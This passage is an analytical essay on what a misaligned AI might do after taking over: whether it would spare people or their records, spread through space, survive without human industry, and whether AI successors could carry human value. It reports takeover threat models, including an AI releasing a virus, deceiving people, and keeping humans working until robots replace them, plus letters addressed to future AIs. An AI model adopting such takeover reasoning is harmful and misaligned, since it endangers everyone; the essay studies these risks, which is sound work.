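0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

In a later comment, Greenblatt said he had become a little less optimistic. He gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would give it a reason to do so, provided that the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, to perhaps 35 percent. He put the chance of something effectively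 like extinction at perhaps 25 percent, and attributed much of the change in his views to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive. They compare their warning to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor would have a slim chance of saving the friend. Soares has said that he hasn't thought much about the exact odds of the stranger outcomes, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe.

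### A small share of a vast total

Greenblatt's argument relies on the claim that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. One reader objected that a billionth of the galaxies an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. The reader imagined someone who values peaches at $5 each and apples at 5 cents. That person would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1 percent of it into apples. An AI that slightly liked having humans around might likewise give every galaxy to whatever it liked most.

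Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, while he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however much else that share could achieve. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even those who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not, and would have no reason to preserve the people who were already using that matter.

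The reader thought Greenblatt's description fit humans better than AIs trained by reward. Another critic doubted that a superintelligence would ignore absolute amounts, because that would make it worse at many other things. Greenblatt still thinks the kind of care he describes is fairly natural, though not guaranteed. They disagree about how an AI's preferences would work, so better estimates of the resources such care would take wouldn't settle the question.

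Even if Greenblatt is right about the form of the AI's care, the AI might also care slightly about a vast number of other things. If a billion causes each had an equal claim to a billionth of its resources, meeting every claim would leave nothing for its main goal, so people would have to compete with the other causes.

### What slight care would mean for records

Turchin estimates that information about humans would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material. A milligram is less than one part in 10^30 of the Earth's mass, so an AI that cared far too little about people to spare them could still care enough to preserve their books.

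It is unclear how many AIs would fall into this gap. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that an AI would be willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive, which is at least a million times what he thinks that would take. Few AIs would keep the books but not the people if most either cared that much or didn't care at all, but many could if how much they cared varied smoothly over many orders of magnitude.

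Keeping the library would take few resources, but that helps much less if the AI chooses like the peach buyer. Another of Greenblatt's readers estimated that a kilogram of the best possible computer could perform about 10^35 operations per second. A milligram could then perform 10^29, which by the same reader's figures is about ten million times as many as all of today's computers combined. An AI that wanted computation above everything else would choose the extra milligram of computer over the library. The library might survive only because the AI had not yet reused its material.

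Extinction would also be evidence about the AI. If slight kindness is usually enough to keep people alive, then most of the AIs that let everyone die would have had no kindness, or would have failed to act on it. In Greenblatt's estimates, industrial expansion accounts for about three-fifths of the chance of extinction, and a kind AI would normally have paused its expansion to save people. Records would have a better chance if the takeover itself killed everyone, which accounts for about a fifth of his total. An AI might release a virus because it feared that people would build a rival, and still have enough regard for them to keep their libraries, which would pose no risk to it once everyone was dead.

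Kindness in Christiano's sense is also about what living beings want, and it might not extend to the dead. If it did, the AI would have to consider that many people would want their family photographs kept for ever, while others would want their diaries burned. An AI that respected the wishes of the dead might therefore keep less than one that valued old documents for their own sake.

### Letters to future AIs

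Some people have tried to give a future AI reasons to care about humans by addressing their work to it. J. Storrs Hall addressed the preface of his book *Beyond AI* (2007) to future AIs and urged them to keep the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that people had given them. The artist George Widener draws complicated pictures out of numbers, which he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve. He hopes the pictures will make the AI more interested in keeping people alive.

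Turchin's letter is the most elaborate, with about 40 arguments. He worries that the existing literature on AI risk already amounts to a bad message, since a young AI could read it as instructions for taking over the world. He asks the AI to use a millionth of its resources for benevolence and explains why supporting people alone would take much less. If each person needed ten tons of space station, housing all of humanity would take less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. One section contains "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt an AI forever, and Turchin advises the AI not to read it until it has followed his other recommendations.

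He also makes a request in case the AI refuses. If it has to kill humanity, he asks it to wait as long as possible and then do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them and keeping the information almost for ever. He puts the chance that a message like his would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1 percent.

In a shorter letter published in 2023, James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller argue that sparing people would keep the AI's options open, since it might later find a use for them and bringing them back would probably take a lot of resources. It would also show other powerful agents, including aliens, that they could trust the AI with property and agreements. The letter warns that an apparent chance to kill everyone safely might be a trap or a simulated test. No matter how powerful it was, the AI could not fully control agents it had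 created and sent far away, and some of them might become willing and able to harm it, so it would be safer if there were already a custom of not destroying one's creators. If the AI is determined to kill everyone anyway, they ask it to make sure that it could bring people back.

Chakrabarti (2025) revised this letter to make it less centred on humans, and extended the plea to the ecosystem people depend on. His version adds that humanity is a real example of an intelligent species produced by evolution, and that human ways of making meaning might complement the AI's own. He calls the AI our "mind child", borrowing Moravec's phrase, because it learned from human stories, pictures and arguments. He asks it to put off replacing people, perhaps for hundreds of years, and to consult many thoughtful humans first, but he doesn't ask it to serve people for ever. He also invites it to argue that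 humanity should end, if it thinks human lives contain too much suffering.

One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. The AI agreed that people might prove useful and said it would probably keep them in some form for now. But it planned to become smart enough to work out the best strategy for making squiggles, and after that, uncertainty would no longer give it a reason to keep people. This is a good reply to the argument that an AI would preserve humanity to keep its options open.

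A longer rebuttal, also addressed to future AIs, accepts some of the letter's reasons for keeping humans but denies that they justify keeping billions. It argues that people can conserve three-toed sloths by keeping a few thousand, and that an AI could likewise keep a few thousand humans in a space habitat, where it could shut off the air if they caused trouble. The rebuttal also compares the warnings about simulations to religious threats of punishment, and suggests that humans may be the ones in a simulation, with an AI watching to see whether they enslave the machines they build.

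The letters also have a credibility problem, because Turchin and the others want to live, and an AI would expect them to argue for sparing humanity whether or not it was a good idea. A superintelligence could presumably think of all their arguments itself, along with better ones. Persuading it to keep people for study or as a bargaining chip could also backfire, since neither use requires those people to have lives worth living.

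The letters might have more influence on an AI that is still in training, because the text a model learns from can shape its values. But they would be a tiny part of that text, which would also include the rebuttals, some of which readers posted directly below the letters.

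## Whether AI successors would spread through space, stay on Earth or die out

An AI that cared about people or had a use for their records could keep those records only as long as it lasted. It might spread across billions of galaxies, stay near the Sun, or break down a few decades after the last person died.

### The case for spreading

Nearly all the matter and energy an AI could use is beyond Earth. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future in which AIs hold almost all the power, argues that a superintelligence will be limited in the long run only by the amount of matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe.

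The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies away from us faster and faster, so a probe that leaves too late can never reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the reachable universe, the part that a civilization starting from Earth could still get to, shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. If it contains four billion large galaxies, an AI that waited a century would lose about 80 of them for good. An AI that wanted galaxies would still have a strong reason to go, but losing such a tiny share of the total would give it little reason to hurry.

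### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to settle the whole reachable universe. They wanted to know whether aliens could have reached us, and used a future human civilization as their test case. They assumed that engineers can eventually copy anything found in nature, and that machines can do any task that people can. Both assumptions are at least as plausible for a superintelligence as for a human civilization.

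The project begins by taking Mercury apart. Robots set up one square kilometre of solar panels there, which would supply about 3 gigawatts so close to the Sun. A tenth of that power is enough to launch about 30 kilograms of rock into space every second. Half the material becomes thin mirrors, which collect sunlight in orbit and send power back to Mercury. Making and placing the mirrors takes five years. On these figures, each five-year round multiplies the collecting area by more than 600, so the mirrors would surround the Sun after about six rounds. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the project takes 31 years, and most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four.

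The collectors then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. A rocket would use most of its fuel to accelerate the rest of its fuel, whereas a gun stays behind. But there is no gun at the other end, so each probe has to carry a rocket to slow down. The mass it needs follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

change in speed = *c* × tanh(*u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

Here *c* is the speed of light, *u* measures how much push the fuel gives, *m*₀ is the mass before braking and *m*₁ is the mass that arrives. Fusion fuel has a *u* of about 0.084. To stop from 80 percent of light speed, a fusion probe must begin braking with about 450,000 times the mass that arrives.

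What it delivers is a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment out of local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume one of 30 grams, including its AI and its arms, which gives these results:

| Braking fuel | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
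| Fusion | 80 percent | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kilograms | 40 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

A replicator would land on a planet or asteroid, build collectors around the local star, and launch probes at the other stars in that galaxy. Replicators spreading from the Sun would reach almost every star within two or three generations.

The 30-gram figure looks optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a one-gram acorn can build a large structure that makes more acorns, but an acorn grows in soil and air that other living things have prepared. They also consider a cautious 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, which would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself. With replicators of that size, collecting the energy would take between 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with a journey of billions of years.

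They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would hit a probe with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of the dust. They estimate 31 probes for the farthest galaxies and round up to 40, but with ten times as much dust, the same formula would give about 700 trillion. The AI would then have to shield its probes better, send them more slowly or settle for the nearest galaxies.

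### Schmidhuber's timetable

In a 2016 talk reported in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. He expected AI to settle the galaxy a few million years later, not by the 2050s as the headline says. In June 2017 he said that the expansion would start this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). Axios (2017) reported that he gave a longer estimate of a couple of million years in a *Guardian* interview that year.

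The far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light years away, so reaching it in a few hundred thousand years would require an average of about a quarter of light speed, while reaching it in a couple of million years would require only about 4 percent. Schmidhuber also expects AIs to travel by radio, as data, once machines have carried receivers to the destination.

In his essay for Scientific American, he says that spreading through the rest of the reachable universe would take billions of years, and that the universe will last long enough that there will probably be time to reach all of it. This is true only of the part already within reach, because expansion carries galaxies beyond it away faster than any probe can follow, no matter how much time it has.

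### Whether the probes could work

Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that people could build one fairly soon, perhaps before they have engines good enough to reach other stars. The sender would need to build only the first probe, since probes make the later ones, and the population keeps growing as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. Ellery also estimates that the great majority of stars in the Milky Way's disk formed with enough metal to have planets or asteroids that a probe could mine. He doubts that today's language models could run such a probe, because they learn from text and not from handling objects.

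A probe may not have to copy itself completely. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes a weaker design that relies on local repair, scavenging and spare parts, with established bases occasionally launching new probes. For example, a probe might make its own frame and solar panels but bring its computer chips from home. This would be slower than full self-copying, but it would not require a chip factory on every asteroid.

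### Reasons to stay

An AI with some goals would gain little from expanding to distant stars. If it wanted to be a single mind that thought as fast as possible, a second computer at the nearest star would be nearly useless, because sending a question and getting an answer would take more than eight years. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) makes a similar point about civilizations that value shared knowledge. The expansion of the universe eventually cuts off contact between distant groups of galaxies, so settling them would add little that such a civilization valued.

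An AI might also be impatient. If it valued each year 1 percent less than the year before, a star it couldn't use for 1,000 years would be worth about 1/23,000 as much as one it could use today. Other galaxies, millions of years away at best, would be worth practically nothing. Taking Mercury apart would still be worthwhile, since waiting 31 years would reduce the value of the collectors by only about a quarter. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to be patient, because they face fewer dangers and could switch themselves off during the wait. But an AI's patience could also be an accident of its training, which would make it hard to predict.

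*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilizations may not be able to sustain exponential growth. An AI certainly couldn't in the long run. If its energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would go from using the output of one star to needing that of the whole Milky Way in about 1,300 years, too little time for any probe to cross more than a small part of the galaxy. Growth would have to slow, but the AI could still spread steadily at the speed of its probes.

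An AI's most serious reason to stay on Earth may be the risk that its own copies would turn against it. An AI has an instrumental reason to protect its goal, and a copy on the far side of the galaxy could change its own goal and prepare for war for 75,000 years before the original found out. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast applies the same reasoning to humans, saying we may want to settle some things for all our descendants before they are too spread out to coordinate. An AI that disliked change or couldn't guarantee the loyalty of its copies might decide not to send any.

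### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose another reason for inactivity, which they call the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give up as heat to erase one bit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a physical constant. Good design can avoid most erasures, but a computer still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. Empty space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its final temperature, about 10^30 times lower, and the same energy could then allow 10^30 times as many erasures. An AI aiming to maximize computation would therefore do well to save its energy and stay dormant until then.

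Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the physics. The aestivation argument assumes that a computer has to send its waste heat into the background of space. But the universe is full of things that are not yet in balance with one another, such as hot stars and cold rocks, and an AI can run an engine between them to clear its memory. Erasing each bit this way uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of space. An AI that did this would lose nothing by computing now.

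On their account, waiting benefits a civilization only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the order in it. The hypothesis then becomes an argument for spreading. Even in the original version, civilizations expand to secure their materials before they sleep. So aestivation would explain why an AI was quiet but not why it stayed on its home planet.

### Why one expansionist could be enough

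Each of these reasons might stop a particular AI from leaving, but the galaxies would stay empty only if every AI that could leave chose not to. Armstrong and Sandberg make this point about aliens, and it applies equally to a world of many AIs. If 999 were content with the solar system and one wanted more, that one could send probes. Others might leave to escape a stronger neighbour, since a fast enough probe with a head start can never be caught.

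One of the surest ways for the AIs that stayed to prevent this would be to get there first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that wait quietly in every galaxy and stop anyone else from settling it. An AI that had no other use for space might still send them to keep rivals from gathering strength there. A cautious AI would have to weigh that threat against the risk that the copies it sent out would become disloyal.

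The argument is much weaker if a single AI controls everything, because then only its goals matter. The Recluse scenario, in which an AI keeps a library on one planet forever, is most plausible if the AI has no rivals and can achieve its goals there.

### Running the world without people

An AI can spread only if it first survives the loss of the people who maintain it. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with their factories, mines, chip plants and robots, could keep growing in number without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone.

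Today's AI would not survive long without people. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) suggests, without a calculation, that all computing equipment would stop within a few weeks. Some dams and solar farms might run for longer. Replacing chips would be harder than keeping the power on, because the most advanced machines for printing them have more than 100,000 parts and depend on suppliers all over the world. If half of an AI's chips failed every ten years and it couldn't make more, about one in a thousand would still work after a century.

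*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tests the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, summarizes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep operating without human support.

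The last requirement matters because killing everyone is hard. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many in isolated places. The AI would have to hunt down the survivors while the industry that supported it collapsed. RAND thought this industry "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

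This makes the Ruins scenario less likely than it may seem. An AI that broke down quickly would probably leave survivors, and one that lasted long enough to kill everyone might well last indefinitely. But an AI might also last 20 years and then run out of chips. Or it might release a few hundred million tons of very powerful greenhouse gases, which Vermeer says could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. These gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep killing people after the AI had stopped.

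An AI that planned ahead would avoid the problem by waiting. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND that an AI already in control could take billions of years over its plans. It could keep people working in the power stations until it had robots to replace them. An AI would be likely to strike too early only if it misjudged its own abilities, feared that a rival was about to appear, or had a goal that didn't require it to survive.

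### What robots can do now

Robots are still far from replacing those workers. A humanoid robot called Figure 02 spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it loaded about 90,000 metal parts. It repeated the same operation about once every 50 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, which adds that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes. In June 2026 Figure 02's successor, Figure 03, started a less regular job at the same plant, sorting mixed parts from large containers, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026).

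Humanoid robots at a Chinese car-parts factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and the article says they are at least eight years away from doing skilled jobs such as welding and wiring. UBTech, another Chinese company, says its robots are 30 to 50 percent as productive as people. Jacobs notes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person still has to change the robots' hands for different tasks.

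Industrial robots that aren't humanoid have welded cars for decades. Robots already do about half of all tasks at a Hyundai factory in Singapore, and Samsung plans to automate its factories almost completely by 2030. But all of these plants rely on people elsewhere to mine copper, repair power lines and deal with whatever the robots can't. Without people, an AI would need robots to do this irregular work, which is the kind they now do worst.

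A superintelligence could improve this quickly, because much of the difficulty is in the software that controls the robots. In a separate paper for policymakers, RAND warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But better software alone can't build a chip plant. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* predicts that robots would build more robots and then run human machinery. It identifies chip plants as the main obstacle and gives a rough guess that it might take around a year. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks full self-sufficiency is plausible within 5 to 10 years. If forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 are right, AI could be clever enough to plan human extinction several years before it could survive it.

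### Whether another species could replace us

If people died out and the machines then stopped, animals would be left on Earth. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses whether a species descended from them might build a new civilization, and he doesn't think we can count on it.

Another intelligent species would have plenty of time to evolve on Earth. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, but the Earth should remain habitable for complex animals for several hundred million years. Turchin and Denkenberger's guess of 100 million years, made with their lunar archive in mind, falls well within that period. If apes survived, such a species could evolve sooner, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six to eight million years ago.

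The fossil record is less encouraging. Dinosaurs flourished for more than 160 million years without leaving any sign of technology. Monkeys reached South America at least 35 million years ago, and although some of their descendants crack nuts with stones, none has built anything like a civilization. Intelligence is useful to many animals, but the kind that accumulates knowledge over generations has led to industry only once, and one case is too few to tell us whether that was likely.

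How people died would also matter. A disease that affected only humans would leave the apes alive, while gases that made the planet too hot for people might kill most large animals too. A new civilization would have less easily reached coal because we had burned much of it, although some new deposits might form in 100 million years.

If the AI survived, probably none of this would happen. Life recovered after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago because the darkness and cold eventually ended, but an AI's solar collectors might block the Earth's sunlight permanently. If the AI spared the planet, it would have a reason to watch for clever new species that might become rivals. Sandberg and colleagues observe that the simplest way for an older civilization to control younger ones is to prevent them from arising.

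In a discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant suggests that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data. AIs would act as the first parents and neighbours, and human culture would be restored from internet archives. This would work only if the AI had kept these records.

### What the probes could carry

Books would be easy to take along. Stored in DNA at the density Armstrong and Sandberg use, the 60 terabytes of human books would weigh about half a microgram. Even on a fission probe, which starts out about a million times as heavy as the replicator it delivers, they would add only about half a gram at launch.

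Scans of everyone's brain would weigh more than the replicator, even in the densest storage that Armstrong and Sandberg can reasonably imagine. This is a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, which would hold 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. At 10^17 bits per brain, 8 billion scans would need 16 kilograms of it, more than 500 times the replicator's mass. At Armstrong and Sandberg's much lower figure of 100 terabytes per brain, the scans would need about 130 grams, still four times the replicator's mass. An AI could send the scans on larger probes, or by radio after the receivers were in place. At a trillion bits per second, the books would take eight minutes to transmit, and the larger set of scans about 25 million years.

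Every probe could carry the human library, though most people would probably stay behind. If all 165 billion antimatter probes carried it, there would be more copies of the library than people who have ever lived.

Copying errors are manageable. Suppose a probe carries three copies of every book, and each letter has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each copy. If the probe compares the copies and uses the majority reading, the chance of a wrong letter falls to about three in a trillion. More efficient codes do the same with less duplication, and Ellery proposes several layers of them for the instructions that probes use to copy themselves. He would also limit how many generations a line of probes can produce, so that mutants could not multiply indefinitely.

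Such safeguards might protect a probe's instructions but not its library of books. A probe with damaged instructions can't build a working copy, so it doesn't pass on its errors, but one with a damaged library can still copy itself and pass the damage on. Over many generations, a library that nothing used or checked could decay, much as cave fish lost their eyes. To prevent this, the AI would have to deliberately apply the same error correction to the books, although with only two or three generations of probes, damage would have little time to build up.

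### Whether distant copies would still want the records

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that settlers who travel in short hops will come to resemble the fastest spreaders among them, because at each stop the first to leave claim the next stars. Colonies that spent time on anything else, including maintaining a library, would fall behind. Armstrong and Sandberg think this danger is much smaller if the home system launches probes directly at every galaxy, since goals would have few generations in which to shift. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also suggests that AIs might be competent enough to keep the values of even very distant descendants from drifting.

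Probes sent to other galaxies would have to preserve human records without supervision. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, so an order to restore a neglected archive there would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive. The AI would have to program the probe to keep the records before launch, and would do so only if it valued them itself. If many AIs were competing, the one that spread fastest might not be the one that had kept the records.

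A distant copy could also keep its goals but lose its reason for carrying human records. If the records were there only to help it understand aliens, a probe in a galaxy without aliens could leave them out of its next copy.

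## Whether AI successors could replace what humanity is worth

If an AI killed everyone and then settled a billion galaxies, with a library of human knowledge on every probe, some definitions of "humanity" would imply that humanity had not gone extinct.

### What counts as humanity

Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI built on Earth would count, even if it cared only about the digits of pi. In a 2021 argument for giving great weight to the far future, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants whose moral status (roughly, how much a being's interests count) is at least comparable to ours. These descendants could be a different species and need not be biological.

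| Definition of "human" | Only an unconscious pi calculator is left | Only AI descendants with our moral status are left | Nothing intelligent is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Extinction | No extinction | Extinction |
| Bostrom | No extinction | No extinction | Extinction |

The broader definitions are meant to handle cases like gradual evolution. If people slowly evolved into another species over a million years, no *Homo sapiens* would remain, but few of us would call that a catastrophe. Under his definition, Bostrom can still call the pi calculator an existential catastrophe, because he applies that term to anything that permanently ruins the potential of Earth-originating life.

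Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, objects that these definitions hide a serious disagreement. Two people may both say that we should avoid human extinction even though one wants *Homo sapiens* to continue and the other is working to replace it. Under the Greaves and MacAskill definition, if a worthy enough AI descendant killed all 8 billion of us, "humanity" would still exist, so the killing would be more like genocide than omnicide (the killing of everyone). Torres accepts that people who use the definition could still call this a horrible catastrophe.

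The narrow definition avoids this confusion, but it doesn't settle whether anything of value would be left. Writers have proposed three conditions that AI successors might have to meet: they must be conscious, have aims worth fulfilling, and continue something human.

### Whether anyone would be there

Here, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how consciousness could disappear from a civilization without anyone intending it. In his scenario, digital workers compete for jobs, and employers find it cheaper to split the workers' minds into specialized modules that do one task each. Play, friendship and a sense of self disappear if they aren't economically useful. The result, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland with no children, could be a society richer and more intricate than ours with no conscious beings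 left to benefit from it.

Whether competition would eliminate consciousness depends on whether consciousness is useful. If a mind needs it to plan well, the most productive minds will be conscious. Otherwise, competitors may lose it because it uses resources they could put to other work.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who is unusually sympathetic to misaligned AIs, suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds. His evidence includes octopuses, which many people believe are conscious. Their last common ancestor with us was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness would have evolved at least twice, which is some evidence that it isn't a fluke. But octopuses and people both have neurons, bodies and a need to avoid injury, and an AI in a data centre may have none of these.

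The leading theories of consciousness also differ on whether machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a brain is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialized parts of itself, and software could presumably do the same. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. Its main proponents think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. If they are right, emulations of dead people running on such computers would have almost none either.

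Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions for a test published in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of each theory.

In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up 14 signs of consciousness from several scientific theories. They concluded that no existing AI was a strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models could detect their own internal states. Researchers inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into a model, then asked it whether it detected anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic pointed out that this doesn't show that the model has experiences, since a system might monitor itself without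 feeling anything.

Asking a model whether it is conscious is even less informative, because it was trained on many human descriptions of inner life and its developer may also have trained it to deny having one. As of late 2026, researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in AI.

Opinion is divided on whether AI will have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70 percent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30 and 60 percent. About two-thirds of the 254 researchers who answered a separate question thought that AI capable of suffering could exist at some point. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts in consciousness, so these figures mainly show that few of them rule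 out AI with subjective experience.

Human extinction followed by replacement with AI would be a gamble, because we know that humans have conscious experiences but nobody yet knows whether any AI does.

### Whether its aims would be worth fulfilling

A conscious successor might still make very little of the universe. It could, for instance, replay one pleasant experience until the stars went out.

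Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He thinks value has many parts, and that losing just one can ruin the rest. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition would repeat its best experience forever. A mind that wanted our best feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third mind might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so no one would enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last mind is possible.

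Many people find this view parochial because they can imagine a galaxy of strange beings who find great value in goals we wouldn't understand. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy too, but he thinks the wish for variety and strangeness is itself a human value. He argues that human boredom came from our particular evolution, and that most agents that maximize something would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. Once human values were gone, no remaining agent would want to restore them.

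The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that the argument may prove too much. If a powerful mind pursues one set of values to the limit, the result could look worthless to anyone whose values are even slightly different, whether the two are a human and an AI or two humans. So either we should also be very frightened of a future built around our neighbours' values, or value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. Neighbours do usually share a dislike of repetition and a wish for real friends, so the comparison gives us no reason to think better of the pi calculator. It is a better objection to dismissing every AI whose values differ slightly from ours.

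Barnett objects that an AI's life could be worthwhile even if its goal were arbitrary. A luxury wristwatch has no great moral importance, but the pleasure of getting one you badly want counts for something. A civilization of conscious paperclip makers might get the same kind of satisfaction from paperclips. On some versions of utilitarianism, fulfilling their preferences would be good even if they weren't conscious. Barnett also doubts that real AIs would have such alien goals, because they learn from human writing and would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable.

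Paul Christiano is less hopeful about this kind of AI. In a 2018 essay on when a misaligned AI might be morally valuable, he says optimists think of AIs as children who will spread through space making some odd art. He thinks it is just as accurate to think of them as corporations, like an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing something like profit. In the discussion that followed, he added that we shouldn't count on good experiences arising by chance from goals we don't otherwise approve of, because nothing would be trying to produce them.

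Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI turned the Milky Way's 250 billion stars into paperclip factories and needed one contented supervisor for each star. There would be about twice as many supervisors as people who have ever lived. But a civilization that used the same stars to support good lives might have billions of inhabitants for every supervisor. Barnett's paperclip makers could have value, but only a tiny fraction of what the same stars could have supported.

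Barnett answers that people wouldn't use the stars that way either. Most of us spend money on ourselves and our families, and we rarely create new beings for their own sake. We also like to leave wild places alone, even where a data centre might support many happy minds. If people kept control, the number of conscious AIs would depend mainly on the cheapest way to produce the goods people wanted, much as it would if misaligned AIs took over. One reader disagreed, expecting people to become more altruistic as they grew richer and thought longer about their values. Even a small share of resources devoted to creating good lives could then outweigh everything that ordinary production created by accident.

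Barnett is right to compare AI successors with the future people would actually make, not an ideal one. But his comparison is for total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and don't mind whose it is. Even they should worry about suffering. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that a superintelligence might build worker minds that feel pain if pain were an efficient way to guide their behaviour. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to look for a gentler design. A galaxy of conscious AIs could therefore be better than an empty one, but it would be worse if they were miserable workers.

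Christiano thinks that some misaligned AIs could be good successors. In his main example, people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, and then hand it control of the real world. Its members would not share our exact preferences, but they would have developed as we did. He finds the golden rule compelling here, because if we were the simulated civilization, we would want to be given control. If civilizations everywhere followed this rule, each might rescue others that would otherwise have destroyed themselves.

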